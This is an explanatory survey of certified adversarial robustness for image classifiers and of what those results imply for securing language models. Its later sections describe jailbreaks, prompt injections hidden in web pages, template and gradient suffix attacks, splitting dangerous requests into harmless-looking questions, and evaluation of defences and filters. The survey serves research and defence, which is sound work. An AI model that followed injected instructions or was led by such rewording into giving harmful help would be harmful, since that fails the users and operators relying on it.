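Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and returns the class that f chooses most often over many such noisy copies. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the image before the winner of this vote can change. If f chooses the top class with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, the answer is safe within an ℓ2 radius of

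R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. In practice, researchers assume the worst case, in which all the other votes go to one class. Then p₂ = 1 − p₁, and the formula simplifies to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁).

The proof rests on overlap. Moving the image by δ moves its whole cloud of noisy copies, and if δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely coincide. Cohen and colleagues show that the vote drops most for a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the top class's share falls from p₁ to

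Φ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖/σ )

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁). Every other classifier with the same vote share does at least as well, so the guarantee needs no knowledge of how f works.

Nobody can calculate p₁ exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it:

1. It classifies 100 noisy copies and takes the most common class as its guess.
2. It classifies 100,000 new copies and counts the votes for that class.
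3. From the count it calculates a lower limit for p₁ that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, it returns the class and the radius. Otherwise it abstains.

If σ is 0.5 and a network labels 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies "cat", the lower limit for p₁ is about 0.89 and the radius is 0.5 × 1.23 ≈ 0.61. With only 100 copies and 90 votes for "cat", the limit would be about 0.78 and the radius 0.38. Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and 3.8σ with 100,000, so large radii need a lot of noise.

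### Smoothing on ImageNet

Lecuyer and colleagues had already used smoothing to build the first certified ImageNet classifier, but their proof gave much smaller radii. Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on noisy images and chose the best σ for each radius:

| ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
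| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Larger images help smoothing because they can be classified correctly under more noise. Averaging each 4×4 block of a 224-pixel image gives a 56-pixel image and divides the noise by √16 = 4. A network that is accurate with noise of σ on the small image could therefore be accurate with 4σ on the large one, and the certified radius grows in proportion.

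Training on noisy images lowers clean accuracy. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoids this by placing a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet was only 33% at a radius of 0.5 because its denoiser was weak. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced the denoiser with a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. With a public diffusion model, a public classifier and no further training, certified accuracy was 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 and 54.3% at 1.0. The method runs the diffusion model for a single step because the usual many steps add details that may belong to another class.

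Carlini and colleagues also collected published results for earlier smoothing methods. MACER trains the network to maximise its certified radius, SmoothAdv adds adversarial training, and DRT combines several networks. Certified accuracies were:

| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise (Cohen) | 43.0% | 49.0% | 12.0% |
| SmoothAdv | 57.6% | 56.0% | 20.0% |
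| MACER | 59.0% | 57.0% | 14.0% |
| DRT | 60.2% | 46.8% | 23.4% |
| Diffusion model, no training (Carlini) | 63.0% | 71.1% | 13.1% |

At a radius of 0.5, CIFAR-10 results predict ImageNet results poorly. DRT beats Cohen's method by 17 points on CIFAR-10 but trails it by two points on ImageNet, and the diffusion model's lead over the next-best method in the table grows from 3 points to 14. But scaled by image width, a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to 3.5 on ImageNet, so the last column is the closer match. In that column, DRT is again well ahead of Cohen's method, and the four trained methods rank almost as they do on CIFAR-10, but the diffusion model falls from first place to fourth. Carlini and colleagues suspect that it generates content that wasn't in the original image when the noise is very strong.

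### What a certificate costs

Cohen's program took 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set would take one GPU 64 days, so Cohen and colleagues certified 500 of them. Carlini and colleagues used 1,000 images and 10,000 noisy copies of each. They report that denoising and classifying one ImageNet image took 1.5 seconds, so each certificate would take more than four hours on one GPU. Their CIFAR-10 system processed 825 images per second and would need 12 seconds for 10,000 copies.

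Certification scores from small samples are imprecise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tested certification on only 250 ImageNet images, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about three points.

Predicting without a certificate takes much less computation. Using 100 noisy copies of each image, Cohen's ImageNet classifier returned a prediction in 0.15 seconds and was right 65% of the time, though it abstained on 12% of images. An attacker could make it abstain far more often by pushing the vote close to a tie.

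Several groups have tried to reduce the computation that certificates require, usually by weakening the guarantee. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace most of the noisy runs with a formula for how noise spreads through the network, and report that certification takes almost ten times less computation. Although they argue that the certificates remain valid, their confidence limit covers only sampling error, not the error from treating most of the network as linear near each image, as the formula does.

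In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) openly weaken the guarantee by replacing the certificate with a quick test on one noisy copy of the image. They use held-out images to set how strict the test must be. Averaged over future inputs, the chance that the test approves a prediction changed by an attack is at most 5%. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, it approved 56% of predictions, compared with 70% for full smoothing. It used 51 runs per image instead of 2,000, and 50 of the 51 were for choosing the label. This average guarantee may be good enough for a service with many ordinary users, but it doesn't certify any particular image.

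Smoothing is also limited by having to use one noise level for every image. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) use a second smoothed network to choose the noise level σ for each image. They also certify that choice, since an attacker could otherwise change it, and report the smaller of the two radii. Their ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 48.0% at a radius of 1 and 17.0% at a radius of 2. With σ fixed at 0.5, certified accuracy was 52.4% at a radius of 1 and zero at a radius of 2, so the advantage of their method is that one classifier covers a wider range of radii.

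### How certain the guarantees are

Each of Cohen's certificates has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so among 50,000 certificates, up to 50 could be wrong on average. *LipNeXt* argues that this rate is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it would take many more noisy copies of each image.

The second part of this argument seems overstated, and computing time is a stronger objection to smoothing than the remaining chance of error. In the example with 9,000 votes for "cat", lowering the allowed chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million shrinks the radius only from 0.61 to 0.60, without any extra noisy copies. The largest possible radius falls from 3.2σ to about 3.0σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy depended little on the confidence level.

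Lipschitz certificates use no random sampling, but rounding errors can make them wrong. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found false certificates even from a formally verified program that did its own calculations exactly, because the network's calculations were still rounded. Someone who controls the network's weights can produce false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. Murray proposes calculating how far rounding could move the outputs and allowing for it in the certificate.

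### Why Lipschitz networks lagged

A Lipschitz-bounded network certifies a prediction in a single run by comparing the prediction's margin with a known limit on how fast the network's scores can change. Brau and colleagues consider this the guarantee that currently requires the least computation. However, large networks with a tight limit are difficult to build.

Attention, the main component of transformers, has no Lipschitz constant in its standard form. Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025), in *LIPSHIFT*, explain that a modified form has one, but its value depends on the size of the input, so a tight bound is hard to obtain. One transformer with this modified attention certified 33.1% of CIFAR-10 images and 2.3% of Tiny-ImageNet images at a radius of 36/255. Menon and colleagues replaced attention with an operation that shifts part of the signal to neighbouring positions, and reached 65.2%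 and 28.1%. Both results were still well below those of the best convolutional networks.

Residual blocks, which let ordinary networks grow deep, also loosen Lipschitz bounds. A block that outputs x + F(x) can stretch a change in its input by up to 1 + L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of F. If L is 1, the bound doubles with every block. LiResNet, a 2023 design, makes F linear, so the block multiplies its input by one matrix, I + W. Estimating directly how much this matrix stretches its input gives a much tighter bound. LiResNet made Lipschitz certificates practical on ImageNet.

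Orthogonal layers give tight bounds but are slow to compute. The BRO layer of Lai and colleagues reduces the work by building each orthogonal matrix from a narrow matrix V:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

This reverses every direction in the span of V's columns and leaves orthogonal directions unchanged, so no vector changes length. If V has n columns, the program only has to invert an n×n matrix. Lai and colleagues also argue that limiting a network's Lipschitz constant restricts what it can learn, which makes large margins hard to achieve even on the training images.

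### Scaling to two billion parameters

LipNeXt, which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson published in January 2026, was designed to remove these obstacles to size. Earlier methods recalculate an orthogonal matrix from unrestricted parameters at every step. LipNeXt instead rotates the existing orthogonal matrix X by a small amount:

X ← X · exp(A)

where Aᵀ = −A, which makes exp(A) orthogonal. Large networks need low learning rates, so A is usually tiny, and the program can replace exp(A) with I + A + A²/2. If the size of A is 0.05, the error is at most about 0.05³/6, or two parts in 100,000. These errors build up, so after every epoch the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

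LipNeXt also drops convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves length only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. The network therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, split equally between the four directions, and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel gave 67.4%, perhaps because information about position was lost.

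These operations are simple enough to train in a 16-bit format, in which LiResNet was unstable. A LipNeXt with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per ImageNet epoch on eight GPUs, less than the 10.5 minutes for BRONet, Lai's network, which has 86 million. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was:

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | At 36/255 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 35.0% | 14.2% |
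| LiResNet, improved | 83 million | Yes | 38.3% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 40.3% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 41.2% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks for the two radii. At a radius of 1, the largest one beat LiResNet by 8.2 points, but it was about forty times as large. At 36/255, it beat BRONet by 3.6 points when BRONet was trained without generated images, but by only half a point when BRONet was trained with them. Generated images therefore improved BRONet by about 3 points, nearly as much as LipNeXt gained over BRONet from a new design and a more than twentyfold increase in size. Nobody has yet reported a LipNeXt trained on ImageNet with generated images.

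Smoothing still has much higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt. At a radius of 1, Carlini's classifier certified 54.3% of images, and even Cohen's ResNet-50 from 2019 certified 37%. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points. At that rate, LipNeXt would need eleven more doublings to match Cohen's network. LipNeXt is faster, however, because it needs one run per image, while Carlini's classifier needs 10,000.

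### Wider networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

*LipNeXt* also reports what happened when the same design grew wider on different datasets. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, doubling the width from 1,024 to 2,048 channels lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. On a random 400 of the ImageNet classes, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose with every increase in width, from 22.9% at 1,024 channels to 30.0% at 4,096. The table compares the same doubling of width on every dataset:

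| Dataset and radius | Training images | 1,024 channels | 2,048 channels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 50,000 | 71.2% | 73.2% | +2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 108/255 | 50,000 | 45.9% | 43.3% | −2.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 108/255 | 50,000 | 21.8% | 22.2% | +0.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 108/255 | 100,000 | 15.2% | 18.0% | +2.8 |
| 400 ImageNet classes, 1 | About 510,000 | 22.9% | 26.2% | +3.3 |

Hu and colleagues attribute the decline on CIFAR-10 to a shortage of data. They call it robust overfitting, although it appears here as the network grows, whereas Rice and colleagues had seen it as training went on. Results with generated images support this explanation. Adding these images raised the 2,048-channel network's certified accuracy by 11.6 points at 108/255, to 54.9%, and by 6.0 points at 36/255. With generated images, widening the network to 2,896 channels raised certified accuracy at 108/255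 by another 0.9 points. The earlier decline came with a different increase in network size, so this result does not directly test whether more data reverses it.

CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but showed no decline, so the number of images cannot be the whole explanation. CIFAR-100's classes are harder to tell apart, and the networks' clean accuracy on it was below 58%. The networks were probably still too limited to fit its training images closely, in which case extra width would help more than it hurt.

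The difference in radii matters even more. Scaled by image width, a radius of 1 on a 224-pixel image corresponds to 1/7 ≈ 0.143 on CIFAR-10, almost exactly 36/255. At that radius, the wider network did better on CIFAR-10 as well. It did worse at three times that radius, equivalent to about 3 on ImageNet, which Hu and colleagues did not test. The wider CIFAR-10 network also gained 3.5 points of clean accuracy, so part of the change may be a shift towards clean accuracy and small radii, and different training settings might undo that shift.

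The contrast between the two datasets is therefore less sharp than it first appears, but it is still a reason not to reject a method for failing on CIFAR-10. Anyone who judged LipNeXt by its CIFAR-10 results at 108/255 would have stopped at 64 million parameters, but its ImageNet results kept improving up to two billion. A failure on CIFAR-10 is good evidence against a method only if the cause of the failure would also be present at scale. A shortage of images is much less of a problem on ImageNet, and researchers can easily check for it by adding generated images to CIFAR-10. If a method still fails with plenty of data and at a comparable radius, they have more reason to drop it.

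On ImageNet too, making the network larger did not always help. With the width fixed at 2,048, going from 8 to 32 layers raised certified accuracy on the 400 classes from 22.4% to 26.2%, but 128 layers gave only 26.8%, slightly less than 64 layers did.

### Interval-based methods

Interval-based certificates have made the least progress on ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues and De Palma and colleagues ran their ImageNet experiments on images shrunk to Tiny-ImageNet size. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues wrote that nobody had shown methods of this kind to be feasible on networks large enough for ImageNet. At the end of 2025, Sun and colleagues still described deterministic methods, including the interval-based ones, as scaling poorly to large models. That assessment comes partly from researchers who have worked on interval-based training, since two of the group, Mao and Vechev, had helped create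 its main benchmark.

Depth is one reason these guarantees are hard to obtain on ImageNet. Suppose training limits the intervals' growth, relative to the signal, to a factor of 1.2 per layer. After the seven layers of Mao and colleagues' network, the intervals are 3.6 times as wide as at the start. After 50 layers they are about 9,000 times as wide, and the bounds are useless. Training can hold the growth closer to 1, but only by restricting the weights further, which lowers accuracy that is already hard to achieve with 1,000 classes.

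A slower verifier can tighten the bounds, but the computation it needs grows quickly with the size of the network. SABR and MTL-IBP, the leading methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, depend most on such a verifier, so their lead there is little evidence of what they could certify on full-sized ImageNet images.

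## What small image classifiers can show about language models

Some researchers also use CIFAR-10 results to predict how hard language models will be to secure. Bartoldson and colleagues find it concerning that there is no strong defence for such a simple dataset, because this suggests that making much larger systems robust may be impractical or even impossible. This extrapolation goes further than one from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, because the inputs, the attacker's aims and the available defences all change.

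Most attacks on language models are jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives help it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads while doing a task for someone else.

### The toy-problem argument

Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published image defences, made the argument to AI alignment researchers in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. By his count, his field wrote more than nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem. He advised the researchers not to choose a problem that is a "strict superset" of adversarial examples, because they would then have to solve adversarial examples as well.

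The argument has three premises:

1. After long effort, nobody has made CIFAR-10 classifiers robust to small changes.
2. Securing a language model includes this problem or is at least as hard.
3. Making models larger does not remove the weakness by itself.

The first premise is true, although Carlini's claim that progress has plateaued is a little strong, because the top AutoAttack score rose by almost nine points between 2021 and 2026. He also concedes that the problem may have been too hard, because the attacker knows everything about the network. A company that keeps its model's parameters secret faces a weaker attacker.

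The second premise is literally true of language models that accept pictures. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested such models on photographs that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard chatbot. A version of OpenAI's o1 model did far worse on the altered photographs than on the originals, and leading commercial models were less robust than smaller, adversarially trained ones.

A language model can refuse to explain how to make a bomb without being able to recognise every altered picture of a cat, so defending a model against text attacks does not require solving the image problem. The premise therefore depends on text being at least as hard to defend as images, which needs separate evidence.

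### Objections to the comparison

One objection is that an attacker has fewer values to change in a prompt than in an image. Carlini accepts that this might make defence a lot easier, since a large picture has about a million continuous values, while a prompt may have a thousand words. But fewer dimensions do not always mean fewer possible inputs. If each of 1,000 positions can hold any of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts, while an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows at most 17³⁰⁷² ≈ 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of a CIFAR-10 image. Text is harder to search mainly because an attacker cannot change a word by a small fraction and see whether the loss rises. Researchers testing a defence face the same difficulty, and Carlini's main worry is that someone could solve the problem for text and nobody would be able to tell.

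It is difficult to specify what a language model must never write, because an attacker can split a dangerous request into questions that each look harmless. This weakens another objection to comparing language models with image classifiers, which is that defending a language model is simpler. According to this objection, a classifier has to label guacamole as guacamole and never label a cat that way, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context.

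The most persuasive objection to applying CIFAR-10 results to language models is that operators can defend the whole system around a language model. A CIFAR-10 classifier must choose one of ten labels for every picture, and a monitor can infer almost nothing from that label about whether an attack took place. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that a program can check a language model's inputs and outputs for harmful content, and that such filters have worked well in tests. Operators can also monitor each user's behavior over time.

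Suppose a model produces a harmful answer in 10% of attempts and a filter catches 90% of those answers. One attempt in a hundred then succeeds, and an attacker with 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the operator closes the account the first time the filter catches something, the chance falls to 10%, however many more attempts the attacker had planned. These figures assume that the attacker cannot open another account and that the model and the filter fail independently, though a capable attacker would look for wording that defeats both. Still, the CIFAR-10 benchmark includes no protection like this, so a poor record there is weak evidence of how well it can work.

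### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that adversarial problems have become harder in every respect since the field turned to language models. Carlini is one of the paper's four authors, so it does not independently support his talk, but Schwinn and colleagues reached similar conclusions separately.

Their first reason is that attacks on language models have no fixed radius, or limit on how far the attacker may change the input. On CIFAR-10, replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog doesn't reveal a flaw in the classifier, so the rules allow only changes that should leave the cat recognizable. Dangerous requests have no such limit, because the model should refuse them in any wording. Researchers therefore usually let the attacker enter any text. Some also let the attacker retrain the model, which would be a pointless test of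 an image classifier, since anyone can train one to be wrong.

A successful attack on a language model is also hard to define. An image classifier's label is right or wrong, but people disagree about which answers are harmful, and researchers usually use another language model to judge them. These judges make mistakes, and some count every answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing dangerous. A defence can also score almost perfectly by using a filter that resembles the judge, because the two then miss the same harmful answers.

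A judge that mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones can make a language model look less robust than it is, so the model's robustness score, unlike a CIFAR-10 classifier's, is not an upper bound on its true robustness.

Finally, language models lack an attack that is both fast and strong. PGD finds damaging changes to most pictures within seconds, but gradient methods work much less well on text, and human experts still outperform automated attacks. Schwinn and colleagues add that a standard check on image attacks doesn't work for language models. If a tester removes the limit on how much an attack can change an image, accuracy should fall to zero, and if it doesn't, the test is faulty. Attacks on language models have no such limit to begin with and often still fail, so a low success rate may mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is weak.

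Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but think the worst case has barely improved. They recommend that scientific work focus on narrow, formal problems, such as limiting the attacker to a prefix of fixed length. Schwinn and colleagues suggest training a model to withhold a secret unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. A program could then check success exactly, and researchers would know in advance that a successful attack exists. Both groups are in effect proposing a counterpart to CIFAR-10 for language models. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that such a benchmark could create a false sense of security, as happened with images, where defences that resisted changes within a fixed radius often failed against simple changes of colour.

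### Model size and adversarial training

The third premise, about scale, can be tested directly. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, 2024) used two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They turned most of the models into classifiers, for example to detect spam or judge film reviews, so that success was as clear as on CIFAR-10. Their attacks added a short string of tokens to each text.

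Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, a gradient-guided attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 new examples to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation.

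Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation the attacker and defender need. For every model size, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate with less than double the computation. For example, if the attacker's computation grows as the defender's to the power 0.8, then after ten doublings the defender uses 1,024 times as much as before and the attacker only 256 times as much. But larger models started from a better position, and Howe and colleagues think the defender could eventually gain the advantage if that trend continues.

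In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed the Pythia data following a preregistered plan. The computation needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large needs about four times as much (95% interval 2.6 to 6.0). The computation used for original training grew roughly tenfold over the same increase in size, because all the Pythia models trained on about the same amount of text. Larger models therefore needed more computation for defence, but it was a smaller share of the total. The result covers small classifiers under one kind of attack, and Canale makes no claim about today's leading models.

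There is less evidence on chatbots, and it is more mixed. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven open models. Jailbreaks tended to succeed less often against the larger ones, but the correlation (−0.64) was not statistically significant. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three models that score the quality of answers, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust.

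The attacker's ability also matters. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings. Attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. A new model can therefore look robust only because the attacking model is out of date.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much computation an attack needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. They compared a gradient attack with one that inserts the request into ready-made templates, on three sizes of Qwen2.5. Costs are in trillions of operations:

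| Parameters | Gradient attack, cost | Gradient attack, success within ten steps | Template attack, cost | Template attack, success within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

The gradient attack took 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest. Most of that increase probably comes from running a model 14 times the size, and little from extra attempts. The template attack took only 2.8 times as much compute and still nearly always worked. An attacker would choose the templates, so the largest model's resistance to the gradient attack gives it little protection.

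Overall, scale makes language models somewhat more robust, particularly when combined with adversarial training, as it did for large image models on ImageNet. None of these studies shows that scale eliminates their vulnerability to attack, or that robustness levels off as Bartoldson and colleagues predict it will near 90% on CIFAR-10.

### More computation at answering time

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and they can use more or less computation to do so. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack, without adversarial training for the tasks tested.

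In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage controlled by the attacker. In another, it answered questions using a web page that contained hostile instructions. As the model reasoned for longer, the attack success rate fell towards zero in most of these settings. Longer reasoning also improves ordinary performance, whereas adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

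But an automated attacker that kept rewording requests for harmful information usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous rules, because the attacker often removed the harmful intent and asked for general information the model was allowed to give. They may be right, but this also means the clearest gains came from tasks with an exact definition of success, which real misuse often lacks.

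Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. Each average comes from 20 successful prompts. If every attempt at a given level had the same chance of success, the standard errors would be about 2.5 attempts at the lowest level and 5 at the highest, so the averages at those two levels differ by only about two standard errors.

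*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on 12 open models. One of them, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of injected instructions when its reasoning was limited to 100 tokens, and about 75% when the limit was 16,000. More reasoning again brought no clear gain against harmful requests.

The benefit reversed when Wu and colleagues assumed that attackers could read the reasoning and counted anything malicious in it as a failure. Another model's robustness to injected instructions then fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. Wu and colleagues explain that if each token has a chance p of revealing something it should not, the chance that at least one of L tokens does so is 1 − (1 − p)^L. If p is one in 10,000, that chance is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

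### Which lessons carry over

The most important lesson from image research is that defences need to be tested against attacks adapted to them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warned that most proposed defences soon turned out to have been tested incorrectly or incompletely. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same pattern in language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They adapted attacks to 12 recent defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Testing a language model defence only against a fixed list of old attacks is about as weak a test as evaluating an image classifier only against FGSM.

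Reporting how much effort an attack took matters even more for text. Ehghaghi and colleagues describe two models, one that complies with a harmful request on the first attempt and one that complies on the tenth. With a limit of ten attempts, both have a 100% attack success rate.

Hidden settings can also distort comparisons between language models. Schwinn and colleagues list differences in how programs split text into tokens, format conversations and round a model's parameters, any of which can be mistaken for the effect of a new method. The stage of training also matters. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Template attacks succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage of training on example answers, and on 90% after the last stage. As in robust overfitting, the final version was not the most robust, though the cause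 may be quite different.

A certificate that an image classifier's prediction won't change within a fixed pixel radius has no useful counterpart in text. Small changes to pixel values usually don't change what a picture shows, but adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. A proof that a language model's answer stays the same under any change of up to three words would not cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request.

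A 15-epoch triangular schedule does not transfer to language models either. It suits a network that sees the same 50,000 images many times, whereas developers usually train language models on most of their text only once and add safety training afterwards. One-step training collapses at step sizes measured in brightness levels, which text does not have. The broader warning about training on attacks that take little compute seems to apply. When Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models on random strings, the gradient-guided attack's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% on the small models, but the larger models gained much less protection.
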